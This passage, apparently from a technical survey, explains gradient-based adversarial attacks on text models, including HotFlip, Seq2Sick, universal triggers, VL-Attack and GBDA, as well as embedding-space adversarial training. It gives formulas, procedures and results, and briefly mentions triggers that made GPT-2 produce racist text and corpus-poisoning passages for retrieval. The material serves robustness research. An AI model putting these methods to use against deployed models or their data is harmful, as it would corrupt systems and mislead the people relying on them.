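The weighted sum is usually not the embedding of a word. In the earlier example, suppose there is a third word at (0, 3). The directions to the two alternatives are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the slopes are 2 and −1, and the weighted sum points along (2, −1), as before. To return to text, Sato and colleagues substitute the word with the largest weight, here the one at (1, 0), instead of searching for the word nearest to the perturbed point. This works for any step size, so a small step cannot return the original word.

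Sato and colleagues attacked an LSTM for sentiment and topic classification and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, for finding grammatical errors. In one film review, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" moved the prediction from negative to positive. The meaning is almost identical, so this is a convincing adversarial example. In another case, the largest weight was on the direction from "better" to "worst". That substitution would also change the correct label, so it would not be a valid attack, but Sato and colleagues count it as a success because they aimed to make perturbations that people could interpret.

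The paper shows a handful of adversarial texts but reports no attack success rate, so it gives little evidence of how strong the attack is. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), a survey, describes the examples as more readable than those from an unrestricted search in embedding space, but offers this only as an impression.

### Returning to words at every step

Cheng and colleagues responded to the 100 failures by including the return to real words in the search itself. Their attack, also called Seq2Sick, applies projected gradient descent with the set $W$ of word embeddings as the allowed set. After every gradient step it replaces each embedding with the nearest one in $W$. The search solves

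$$\min_{\delta}\;L(x+\delta)+\lambda_1\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2+\lambda_2\sum_i\min_{w\in W}\|x_i+\delta_i-w\|_2
\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i+\delta_i\in W,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to the embedding at position $i$, and $L$ is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal.

The first penalty is a group lasso, which keeps the number of changed words small. At each step it shortens every $\delta_i$ by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that amount. If the amount is 0.5, changes of length 3.0, 0.4 and 0.2 become 2.5, 0 and 0, so only the first word's embedding is still changed. The more common penalty, the squared length, would shrink all three by the same factor and leave none at exactly zero. Cheng and colleagues found that using the squared length changed most of the words.

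The search tended to drift into regions with few or no words, so the second penalty pulls embeddings towards the nearest real word. This penalty is zero when every embedding belongs to a real word, so it can affect the search only between a gradient step and the next projection.

Projecting after every step leaves the problem of small steps in place and can make it worse. In the two-word example, a search that takes a step of 0.2 and then projects will return to (0, 0) every time. If it projected only at the end and the gradient stayed the same, two such steps would add up to 0.4 and reach the other word. Seq2Sick therefore needs each step to be long enough to reach a new word on its own. Later projection methods are designed to prevent this stalling.

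The full attack worked far better than a single projection at the end. On three sets of news sentences, it made one chosen keyword appear in the summary at least 99.6% of the time by changing about two words per sentence. With three keywords, the success rate fell to between 37.4% and 43.0%, and the attack changed about nine words. In a separate test, the attack made the summary differ from the original summary at every position for 84.2% to 86.0% of sentences by changing two or three words out of 30 to 36.

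Some of these successful attacks changed the meaning of the input. To get the keywords "police arrest" into a summary, the attack rewrote "north korea is entering its fourth winter" as "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". The new input mentions detectives and an arrest, so a summary that mentions them too is hardly wrong. In translation, "A child is splashing in the water" became "A children is unionists in the water". Cheng and colleagues argue that their examples preserve meaning because a sentiment classifier gave a different result for only 2.2% of 500 altered news sentences, but that test would miss most changes of fact.

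The attacked models were LSTMs that summarize text or translate it into German, not classifiers. The search doesn't depend on the task, so replacing $L$ with the margin loss would turn it into an attack on a classifier. Cheng and colleagues also tried one transformer that reads word pieces, and found that the one-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate. They attribute this to transformers being more robust. Another possible reason is the vocabulary, since the nearest neighbour of a token may be a fragment that makes no sense in that position. Because the models differ in both architecture and vocabulary, this single comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

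### Training on perturbations that never become words

The return to words is necessary only if someone has to read or submit the result. In adversarial training, where the model learns from perturbed versions of its own training examples, the perturbed embeddings can go straight into the layers above. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, did this with a recurrent network. For each training text they compute the gradient $g$ for all the word embeddings together and add

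$$r=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},$$

a perturbation of fixed length $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss on the perturbed embeddings. The extra cost is small, because backpropagation already provides the gradient. As *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) points out, the perturbed embeddings typically no longer correspond to any word.

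According to Sato and colleagues, Miyato and colleagues proposed the method only as a regulariser, to reduce overfitting and improve accuracy on ordinary text, and said that it was not a defence against attackers. When Sato and colleagues ran it on IMDB reviews, the test error rate fell from 7.05% to 6.12%. Random perturbations reduced it only to 6.74%, so the direction of the gradient accounts for much of the gain. Sato and colleagues' own version, which moves only towards real words, reached 6.08%, almost the same as the original method.

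Researchers later used similar training to make BERT robust. Two such methods, PGD-AT (which uses projected gradient descent) and FreeLB, take several gradient steps in embedding space. This training would be an attractive defence if it made a classifier robust to changes in the text, because it needs no candidate sets or search for replacement words. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested this in *TextGrad* on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled by sentiment. They trained BERT classifiers in several ways and attacked each one with three query-based attacks and their own white-box attack, TextGrad, which replaces real tokens. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on texts altered by TextFooler or TextGrad. The table gives each classifier's accuracy before the attacks and its adversarial accuracy under each attack, in per cent.

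| Training | Before attack | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.14 | 6.04 | 15.98 | 12.63 | 12.47 |
| FreeLB (embeddings) | 93.52 | 7.30 | 26.19 | 14.66 | 18.84 |
| PGD-AT (embeddings) | 92.31 | 10.15 | 23.72 | 12.52 | 15.49 |
| TextFooler edits | 88.16 | 16.03 | 49.70 | 20.81 | 19.82 |
| TextGrad edits | 80.40 | 50.58 | 33.94 | 27.62 | 41.13 |

Training in embedding space gave almost no protection against TextGrad. Among the sentences each classifier had labelled correctly, the attack changed the label of 93.5% for the standard classifier, 92.2% for FreeLB and 89.0% for PGD-AT. FreeLB did better against TextFooler, gaining about ten percentage points without losing ordinary accuracy, so it may still be worth using. But when a developer describes a text classifier as adversarially trained, it matters whether the training used perturbed embeddings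 or altered texts.

The likely reason is that word embeddings are far apart, which is also why a small step returns to the original word. PGD-AT took five steps with a step size of 0.03, and FreeLB took two with a step size of 0.1. Such training teaches the classifier to give the same label in a small region around each original embedding. Replacing a token moves the embedding out of that region, and no text can produce most of the points inside it.

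Training on TextGrad's edits raised adversarial accuracy under TextGrad to 50.58%, but that figure probably overstates the general benefit, because training and testing used the same attack. Training on TextFooler's edits shows the same bias, with accuracy of 49.70% under TextFooler and only 16.03% under TextGrad. Under the three query-based attacks, which it had not seen in training, the TextGrad-trained classifier kept an accuracy between 27.62% and 41.13%, still better than either embedding method under each attack. The protection carried over best to BAE, possibly because BAE, like TextGrad, takes its replacements from a masked language model.

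Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 93.14% to 80.40%, so the more robust classifier got about one in five of them wrong. Hou and colleagues consider the tradeoff worthwhile, but whether it is depends on how often the classifier will be attacked. Part of the loss may come from the training data. If some of TextGrad's edits change a sentence's sentiment but the sentence keeps its original label, the classifier learns to disregard words that carry sentiment, which would make it less accurate on ordinary reviews.

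## Scoring every token swap with one gradient

Attacks that step through embedding space first pick a point and then look for a word near it. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) instead starts with the replacements that the vocabulary allows and uses the gradient to predict how much each one would raise the loss. Every candidate is a real token, so the attack never has to map an arbitrary point in embedding space back to text. Most of the paper's experiments changed single characters, but the calculation is the same for words and word pieces.

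### The first-order estimate

Replacing token $a$ at position $i$ with token $b$ changes that position's one-hot vector in two places: the 1 at $a$ becomes 0 and the 0 at $b$ becomes 1. The change is therefore a vector with −1 at $a$, +1 at $b$ and 0 everywhere else. Its dot product with the gradient of the loss for the one-hot input gives the predicted change in loss:

$$\Delta L\;\approx\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,b}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,a}}\;=\;(e_b-e_a)\cdot g_i .$$

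Here $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two tokens' embeddings, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The two forms agree because the one-hot gradient is $E g_i$, which contains the dot product of $g_i$ with every row of the embedding table. The estimate is first-order, so it assumes the loss keeps changing at its initial rate from one embedding to the other.

One forward and one backward pass give $g_i$ at every position, and a single matrix product then scores every swap. For a 50-token review and BERT's vocabulary, that product takes 50 × 30,000 × 768, or about 1.2 billion, multiplications. A forward pass takes roughly 4 billion, because BERT has almost 90 million weights outside its embedding table and applies nearly all of them to each token. Once the gradients are known, ranking all 1.5 million single-token replacements takes less computation than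 testing one of them with a forward pass.

The formula has uses beyond attacks on classifiers. For example, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to choose token changes that make a model's output less useful for training a copy.

### Searching for several edits

Many texts need more than one edit to fool the victim. Trying every combination of $r$ replacements in a text of $L$ tokens, with a vocabulary of size $|V|$, would take $\binom{L}{r}|V|^r$ forward passes. Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search instead. It scores all single swaps in the original text and keeps the best $b$ altered texts. It then computes a new gradient for each of these, scores all possible next swaps, and again keeps the best $b$ overall. The search repeats this step until a text fools the victim or reaches $r$ edits.

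The score of a sequence of edits is the sum of the estimates along the way. For edits $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, it is

$$\frac{\partial L(x_0)}{\partial c_1}+\frac{\partial L(x_1)}{\partial c_2}+\frac{\partial L(x_2)}{\partial c_3},$$

where $x_0$ is the original text, $x_1$ contains the first edit and $x_2$ the first two. Computing a fresh gradient after each edit matters because one edit can change the effect of the next. The whole search needs about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. A beam search that measured the real loss of every swap would need about $brL|V|$ forward passes.

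Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of beam search on 100 short texts, which averaged 44 characters and used an 80-character alphabet. Both fooled the target classifier on every text. The table shows how many edits each search needed and how long it took.

| Edits needed | Texts, real loss | Time, real loss | Texts, estimate | Time, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 10.3 s | 34% | 0.11 s |
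| 2 | 29% | 70.2 s | 29% | 0.93 s |
| 3 or more | 12% | 705 s | 37% | 2.7 s |

The estimate made the search 75 to 260 times faster, even with a beam of 10 instead of the other search's 5, but the gradient-based search needed one more edit on average. The first row indicates how accurate the estimate was. At least 59 of the texts had a single edit that would fool the victim, and the gradient-based search found one for only 34.

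Insertions and deletions are harder to score because they shift the characters that follow. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat each as a series of flips within a word. Deleting the first letter of "ships" gives "hips", which means changing "s" to "h", "h" to "i", "i" to "p", "p" to "s", and the final "s" to padding. The estimate for the deletion is the sum of the estimates for these five flips, divided by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of flips. Without the division, edits near the start of a long word could score highly just because they involve more flips.

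This works because the victim model pads every word to a fixed length, so the shift stops at the end of that word. In a transformer, inserting a token shifts every later token, so the estimate would have to add up the changes at all those positions. Flips made up most of the edits in the classification experiment anyway.

### Results on characters

The victim model built a vector for each word from its characters and passed these vectors to an LSTM, which sorted AG News stories by topic. The attack could change at most one character per word and 10% of the characters in the story, and it could not turn a word into another word from the vocabulary. In a story about a South African township, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence).

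HotFlip changed the label of more than 90% of the stories even when Ebrahimi and colleagues required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong label. It altered 5.28% of the characters on average, or 4.1% when 50% confidence was enough. Nearly all of the attack's success came from the gradient. At the 50% threshold, the same number of random changes succeeded on only 2.7% of stories, and a beam search guided by random numbers instead of gradients succeeded on 6.2%.

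People had much less trouble with the altered stories than the victim model did. Crowd workers labelled 300 original stories and 300 altered ones that the model had misclassified. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered stories, which is good evidence that the alterations usually preserved the correct label.

Because the estimate takes little computation, it also made it practical to create altered texts during training. Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped 20% of the characters in each training text, using one gradient to choose all the flips at once. Training was four to five times slower, but it reduced HotFlip's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. The error rate on unaltered stories also fell slightly, from 8.27% to 7.65%. In a conference poster of the same title, they attribute the attack's remaining successes to its beam search, which is stronger than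 the one-gradient attack used in training. They also found this training more effective than Miyato and colleagues' method of perturbing embeddings, which is consistent with the weak protection that embedding-space training later gave BERT.

### Results on words

For word swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that classified film-review sentences from SST. They required the replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech. They also excluded very common words such as "the" and different forms of the same word. They measured similarity with vectors fine-tuned on the sentiment task, to separate opposites such as "good" and "bad".

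Under these rules, the attack produced only 41 adversarial examples from 1,821 test sentences (about 2%), each with one or two swaps. Some are convincing. In one, changing "a good name" to "a terrific name" for "a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable" made the classifier label a negative sentence as positive. For 32 of the 41 examples, at least four of five crowd workers agreed that the sentiment had not changed.

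It is hard to tell whether the low success rate reflects a robust victim model, strict candidate rules or poor gradient-based estimates. The rules left few candidates for each word, so measuring the real loss for all of them would have taken little compute and could have shown how many successful swaps the gradient missed. The rules clearly had some effect, because the success rate rose to 22.1% when the attack could instead replace one word with a misspelling outside the victim's vocabulary.

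Later attacks on BERT usually allow more edits or a larger candidate set, so the 2% result does not mean that gradient-based word swaps are weak in general. But a larger set may contain many words far from the original, which makes errors in the estimate matter more.

### When the estimate chooses the wrong word

Suppose the original word is at (0, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1), as in the earlier two-dimensional example. A word at (1, 0) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2, and a word at (3, 3) scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 3 = 3. HotFlip therefore ranks the second word higher. But the second word is about 4.2 units from the original, while the first is 1 unit away, and a linear estimate generally becomes less reliable with distance.

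When the loss is curved, the leading error in the linear estimate grows with the square of the distance moved. If the true change in loss in this example is $2u-v-\tfrac14(u^2+v^2)$ for a word at $(u,v)$, the swap to (1, 0) raises the loss by 1.75. The swap to (3, 3), HotFlip's first choice, lowers the loss by 1.5 and so would raise the victim model's probability for the correct label.

A nearest-word search makes the opposite trade-off. Taking a step of length $s$ times the gradient and choosing the nearest word is equivalent to choosing the word that maximises

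$$g\cdot(e_b-e_a)-\frac{1}{2s}\|e_b-e_a\|^2 .$$

The first term is HotFlip's score and the second is a penalty for distance. As $s$ grows, the penalty vanishes and the search picks the same word as HotFlip. In the example, the nearest-word search picks the word at (1, 0) over the one at (3, 3) for any $s$ below 8.5. HotFlip avoids steps too small to change a word, but it ignores distance.

Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, compared the estimate with the real change in loss. They used it to choose a one-word change to each training text that would lower the loss instead of raising it, so that models would learn little from the data. On an LSTM with random weights, the loss fell by 0.0098, while the estimated fall was 0.0004. They give two results for a trained LSTM. The loss fell by 0.3675 in one, against an estimate of 0.0012, and by 0.4191 in the other, against an estimate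 of 0.0379.

The predictions had the right direction each time but were too small by factors of roughly 25, 300 and 11. An attack needs only the order of the candidates, which a constant factor would preserve, but a factor that varies this much could easily change it. The comparison may exaggerate the error because the formula in the paper leaves out the original word's embedding. This doesn't affect the ranking of words for one position, but it changes the predicted size and can affect comparisons between positions.

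The usual remedy is to use the gradient only to choose a shortlist. The attack takes the $k$ swaps with the best estimates, runs the victim on each altered text, and keeps the swap with the best real loss. In the two-word example, two forward passes would show that (1, 0) is better. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) shortlists 50 tokens for each position. For a 50-token text, this takes 2,500 forward passes per edit, compared with 1.5 million for testing every swap. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) also uses 50 because the estimate "may be loose".

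Re-scoring can't recover a good swap that never reached the shortlist. If distant words fill the top 50 places, the attack may need a longer list or a limit on distance. Restricting candidates to synonyms or words that fit the context can also help, because it removes many of the distant words in advance.

### Triggers that work on many texts

HotFlip starts a new search for every text. *White-to-Black* (2019) describes this as one of its main drawbacks, since nothing learned from one text helps with the next. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead searched for a universal trigger, a short sequence of tokens that would cause the same wrong label when placed in front of any text.

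The attacker chooses a target label $\tilde y$ and minimises the average loss for that label over a batch of $n$ texts. If $g_i^{(j)}$ is the gradient at trigger position $i$ when the trigger precedes text $j$, the best replacement according to the first-order estimate is

$$\arg\min_{b}\;(e_b-e_a)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}g_i^{(j)} .$$

The trigger token has the same embedding in every text, so averaging the gradients first gives the same result as averaging the predicted changes. For sentiment classification, the search began with the trigger "the the the". It took the 20 best candidates for each position, measured their actual loss on the batch, and repeated the process with new batches.

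Wallace and colleagues found that considering several candidates greatly improved results. Keeping more than one partial trigger in a beam search made little or no difference for classification. They also tried taking a small gradient step and returning to the nearest token, but this converged more slowly.

The SST experiment excluded words listed as positive or negative so that the trigger would not change the sentiment. The victim was a bidirectional LSTM. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive sentences reduced its accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On negative sentences, "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. A one-word trigger reduced accuracy on positive sentences to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%. The correct label is still clear because the original sentence is intact, but no reader would mistake the trigger for normal writing.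 *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) argues that simple checks could detect such sequences, and *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes a method for making them look more natural.

Wallace and colleagues attacked entailment models on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, by putting a single word in front of the second sentence. They chose these trigger words using the gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, and also tested them on a third model without using its gradients. The word "nobody" reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less for all three models. On neutral pairs, it reduced accuracy to between 0.53% and 13.61%. Accuracy on contradiction pairs fell much less, by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points.

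The results for "nobody" overstate the models' errors, because starting the second sentence with a negation may mean it no longer follows from the first. "Championship" is a better test, and it also reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to less than 1%, mostly by changing the prediction to neutral.

The gradient may not have been necessary here either. Wallace and colleagues also tried words chosen only by counting which ones occur unusually often in SNLI's contradictions. One of them, "tv", cut the Decomposable Attention model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%. Word counts were enough because the victim models had learned to associate individual words with labels.

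None of these classifiers was a transformer. ESIM uses LSTMs, and Decomposable Attention compares words through attention but lacks a transformer's stack of layers. GPT-2 was the only transformer whose gradients Wallace and colleagues used, and they attacked it as a text generator, making it produce racist text. Because GPT-2 reads word pieces, they converted the trigger to text and tokenized it again after each replacement.

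Averaging over many inputs can be slow with larger models. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) used the same kind of search on BERT-sized retrieval models to try to write a 50-token passage that would rank highly for many queries. Generating one passage took four hours. Replacing each batch of queries with its average vector reduced this to 15 minutes, with similar results. The shortcut suits retrieval because the score is a dot product between the query and passage vectors, which is linear in the query vector. A classifier's loss is not linear in this way, so an attack on one still has to process each text in the batch.

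### Inserting and deleting tokens in BERT

*Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, a different group from the one behind GBDA) applied the first-order estimate to BERT classifiers and added insertion and deletion. Its attack, VL-Attack, uses a special blank token to avoid estimating the effect of shifting all later tokens.

During fine-tuning, Guo, Zhang and colleagues insert a blank token at a random place in each training text and leave the label unchanged, so the victim classifier learns to ignore the blank. An attacker can then treat insertion as replacing a blank with a word, and deletion as replacing a word with a blank.

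Each step of the attack picks one of three operations at random:

- **Replacement** uses HotFlip's estimate, but considers only the tokens that BERT, acting as a language model, finds most likely in that position.
- **Insertion** places a blank in the text and computes the gradient there. It then chooses the token $b$ with the largest $(e_b-e_{\text{blank}})\cdot g_{\text{blank}}$, again from the language model's suggestions. The attack tries the blank in every position, so a text of $n$ tokens needs about $n$ forward and backward passes, which can run in parallel.
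- **Deletion** computes $\alpha_i=(e_i-e_{\text{blank}})\cdot g_i$ for each token and removes the one with the largest value.

The deletion formula seems to have the wrong sign. Replacing token $i$ with a blank is predicted to change the loss by $(e_{\text{blank}}-e_i)\cdot g_i$, which is $-\alpha_i$. Removing the token with the largest $\alpha_i$ should therefore lower the loss the most, which helps the victim model. This may be a misprint, since deletions in the reported experiments worked better than random ones, but anyone reimplementing the attack should check the sign.

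The attack stops when the label changes or when it has edited 30% of the tokens. It skips any step that would bring the USE similarity to the original below 0.5. Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Adversarial accuracy | Tokens edited | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.8% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 0.83 |
| IMDB | 90.4% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.87 |
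| SNLI | 90.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 0.56 |
| MNLI | 85.1% | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0.66 |

The attack had a 96% success rate on IMDB, with about three edits in a 250-token review. It was also stronger than HotFlip on all four datasets when Guo, Zhang and colleagues ran both against BERT. The similarity scores for entailment were much lower, and SNLI's average of 0.56 was close to the minimum the attack allowed.

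The blank token mainly reduced the number of edits. When Guo, Zhang and colleagues used BERT's ordinary mask token for insertion on IMDB, adversarial accuracy rose only to 5.6%, but the share of edited tokens tripled to 3.9%. With random deletion, the figures were 7.9% and 5.3%. A mask marks a missing word in BERT's input, so inserting one can affect the prediction before the attack has chosen a word.

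However, training the blank requires control over the victim's fine-tuning. Someone who downloads a finished classifier has its weights and gradients but no trained blank, and would have to fine-tune it again before using the full method. The result would then describe a slightly different classifier. Developers testing their own model have this control, but it requires more than ordinary white-box access.

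Three native speakers checked examples based on 100 IMDB texts and 100 MNLI texts. They judged that the label had stayed the same in 85% of the IMDB examples and 77% of the MNLI examples. If these samples are representative and only label-preserving changes count as successes, adversarial accuracy would be about 17% on IMDB and 24% on MNLI, instead of 3.5% and 5.3%. The attack would still be strong, but invalid examples could account for much of its apparent advantage over a slightly weaker attack.

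One of the printed MNLI examples keeps its true label after the attack, despite poor grammar. The first sentence originally said that Rome "ceased to be a republic, and became an empire", and the second said that it never ceased to be a republic and did not become an empire. VL-Attack replaced "ceased" with "not come", and BERT's prediction changed from contradiction to entailment. The altered sentence still says that Rome became an empire, so the two sentences contradict each other and BERT's new prediction is wrong.

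## Optimising a probability distribution over tokens

The gradient-based searches described so far keep one or a few altered texts and use the gradient to choose the next edit. GBDA instead gives every vocabulary token a probability at every position, adjusts all these probabilities together by gradient descent, and picks actual tokens only at the end. Guo and colleagues posted the attack as a preprint in April 2021. The version they published that November at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, revised some results and added a test with human readers.

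### Averaging embeddings

The search variable is a matrix $\Theta$ of scores, with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Applying softmax to row $i$ turns its scores into probabilities $\pi_i$, and drawing one token independently from each row produces a text. The attack looks for scores that make such texts fool the victim model on average:

$$\min_{\Theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_\Theta}\big[\ell_{\text{margin}}(z,y)\big].$$

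Backpropagation cannot handle this directly, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the drawn tokens exactly as they were. GBDA therefore gives the victim model a weighted average of embeddings at each position:

$$\bar e_i=\sum_j \pi_{ij}\,e_j=\pi_i E .$$

This is the same matrix product that looks up a one-hot token, except that the weight of 1 is spread over several tokens. In the earlier three-token vocabulary, probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 give the vector (−0.45, 0.29). The layers above process this vector like any other embedding, and it changes smoothly with the scores.

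GBDA's search ends with probabilities over tokens. Every draw from them is a real token, so GBDA never has to look for a nearby one, as an attack that steps through embedding space does. It also keeps the progress made by small steps. In the earlier example with words at (0, 0) and (1, 0), a search that projected after each step of 0.2 always returned to its starting point. If GBDA moves 20% of the probability to the second word, the averaged embedding moves to (0.2, 0) and the next step continues from there.

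The gradient for a single score resembles HotFlip's estimate. Writing $g_i$ for the gradient at the averaged embedding, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Theta_{ij}}=\pi_{ij}\,(e_j-\bar e_i)\cdot g_i .$$

The difference now runs from the current average to token $j$, rather than from the original token, and the result is multiplied by the token's current probability. HotFlip uses one linear prediction for the whole distance between two tokens, whereas GBDA recomputes the gradient as the average moves. This should reduce HotFlip's errors on distant tokens. But during the search, the victim model still receives averages that no text can produce, so it may respond differently to real tokens.

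Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use a similar relaxation to analyse vulnerability without proposing a new attack. They study FinBERT, a financial sentiment classifier, and a separate model that measures meaning. Their index for a text is the largest ratio that very small changes can produce between the squared movement of its FinBERT vector and the squared movement of its meaning vector. They present this as a local approximation because real paraphrases do not form a continuous range.

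### Adding random noise

A victim model can respond quite differently to an even blend of two tokens than to either token alone. GBDA therefore adds noise that makes each blend lean towards particular tokens, as a random draw would. This way of adding noise comes from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016).

It starts from an exact way of drawing a token. For each score, take a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and add $-\log(-\log u)$, which follows the Gumbel distribution. The token with the highest total is then a correct random draw from the softmax probabilities. Picking the highest total has no useful gradient, so Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a softmax:

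$$\tilde\pi_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big((\Theta_{iv}+g_{iv})/T\big)} .$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the Gumbel noise and $T$ is the temperature. All the randomness is in the noise, so for any fixed noise the weights change smoothly with the scores.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise added to them is −0.3, 1.2 and 0.4. The totals are 1.7, 2.2 and 0.4, so an exact draw would pick the second token. At a temperature of 1, the blend contains 34% of the first token, 56% of the second and 9% of the third. At 0.1, the second token has over 99% of the weight, and at 10, the three weights are nearly equal.

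A low temperature makes the blends resemble real draws, but Jang and colleagues explain that it also makes the gradients vary more from one draw to the next. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for a related estimator as "low bias but high variance". Jang and colleagues usually began with a high temperature and lowered it during training, though for one task a constant temperature of 1 was enough. Guo and colleagues do not report their temperature, but their released code, Facebook's *whitebox_attack.py*, uses the library's default of 1.

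An alternative called straight-through Gumbel-softmax runs the model on the real token and uses the blend only to compute the gradient. If GBDA used it, the victim model would receive real tokens throughout the search, but the gradient would come from a slightly different computation than the loss. GBDA uses ordinary Gumbel-softmax, which gave a lower loss in most comparisons in Jang and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits.

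*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had already used Gumbel noise in text attacks on convolutional networks and an LSTM.

### Where the search starts

GBDA sets all scores to zero except those of the original tokens, which start at a constant $C$ of 12 or 15. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the initial probability of an original token is

$$\frac{e^{C}}{e^{C}+50{,}256}.$$

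For $C=12$ this probability is 0.76, so in a text of 43 tokens, a draw before any optimisation would replace about 10 of them with random entries from the vocabulary. For $C=15$ the probability is 0.985, and a draw would replace about 0.7 tokens on average. Raising the starting score from 12 to 15 therefore makes the search begin near the original text instead of near a badly damaged version of it.

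The blends are further from the original than these probabilities suggest. Each of the other 50,256 tokens receives a little weight, and the noise occasionally gives one of them a lot. At a temperature of 1, the original token's share of an average blend is only about 35% for $C=12$ and 86% for $C=15$. The victim model therefore receives quite heavily mixed embeddings at first, even when most sampled tokens would match the original.

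GBDA can replace a token despite the original token's high starting score because it uses the Adam optimiser. At $C=15$, each alternative has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, and the gradient formula multiplies by that number, so plain gradient descent would barely change the alternative's score. Adam divides each entry's step by the recent size of that entry's gradients, which largely cancels the tiny factor. With the learning rate of 0.3 that Guo and colleagues used, a score whose gradient keeps pointing the same way can rise by about 0.3 per step, or about 30 over 100 steps, which is enough to overtake the original token.

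### Penalties that work on blends

The two penalties described earlier, for poor fluency and lost meaning, also need gradients with respect to the scores. GBDA computes both on blends.

For fluency, a language model reads the averaged embeddings before position $i$ and predicts a probability for every possible next token. The penalty weights these predictions by the blend at position $i$:

$$\text{NLL}(\tilde\pi)=-\sum_i\sum_j \tilde\pi_{ij}\,\log p\big(j\mid \bar e_1,\dots,\bar e_{i-1}\big),$$

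where each $\bar e$ is now computed with the noisy weights. If all the weight is on one token at each position, this is the ordinary negative log-probability of a text. Suppose the language model gives "good" a probability of 0.2 after "the food was", and "gouda" a probability of 0.001. The penalty at that position is 1.6 for "good", 6.9 for "gouda" and 2.1 for a blend with 90% "good", so the gradient discourages the unlikely word before it dominates the blend.

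This penalty favours tokens that the language model expects, whether or not they were in the original. On its own, it would lead the attack to replace a rare name with a more common word even if that did nothing to fool the victim. The similarity penalty counteracts this by comparing the language model's vectors for the original tokens with its vectors for the blends. It uses BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) describe as "fully differentiable". For each original token, the gradient passes only through its best match among the blends.

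The weight on this penalty, $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$, is large because BERTScore changes little when an attack edits a few tokens. With a weight of 100, a fall of 0.05 in BERTScore adds 5 to the total loss, which is comparable to the margin $\kappa$ of 3, 5 or 10 in the adversarial loss.

For English, Zhang and colleagues recommend computing BERTScore with vectors from a large RoBERTa model, which reads the whole text, and measuring matches in both directions. GBDA instead uses vectors from a GPT-2-style model, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the text before it, and matches original tokens to new ones but not the reverse. The correlations with human judgement that Zhang and colleagues report may therefore not hold for GBDA's penalty. Even the recommended model had difficulty with sentences that differ only in word order, such as "Flights from New York to Florida"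 and "Flights from Florida to New York". It distinguished paraphrases from non-paraphrases in a set of such pairs with an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The language model must also use the victim's vocabulary, since both models take blends of the same tokens as input. Guo and colleagues could use the public GPT-2 for GPT-2 victims. No existing left-to-right model used BERT's vocabulary, so they trained one on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Anyone attacking a transformer with a tokenizer of its own would likewise have to train a matching language model.

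The paper's fluency penalty sums the terms for all positions, while Facebook's code averages them. With a weight of 1, the paper's formula would penalise a 43-token text about 42 times as strongly as the code does. The code's default similarity weight is also 1, below the paper's range of 20 to 200, so the default settings would not reproduce the published attack.

### The complete procedure

For each text, the attack works as follows:

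1. Set the starting scores.
2. Draw ten sets of Gumbel noise and compute ten blended versions of the text.
3. Run the victim model on the blends to get the average margin loss, and the language model to get the two penalties.
4. Backpropagate the total to the scores and update them with Adam.
5. After 100 rounds of steps 2 to 4, draw one real token for each position.
6. Convert the tokens to text, tokenize the text again and run the victim model on it.
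7. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise repeat steps 5 and 6, up to 100 draws in total.

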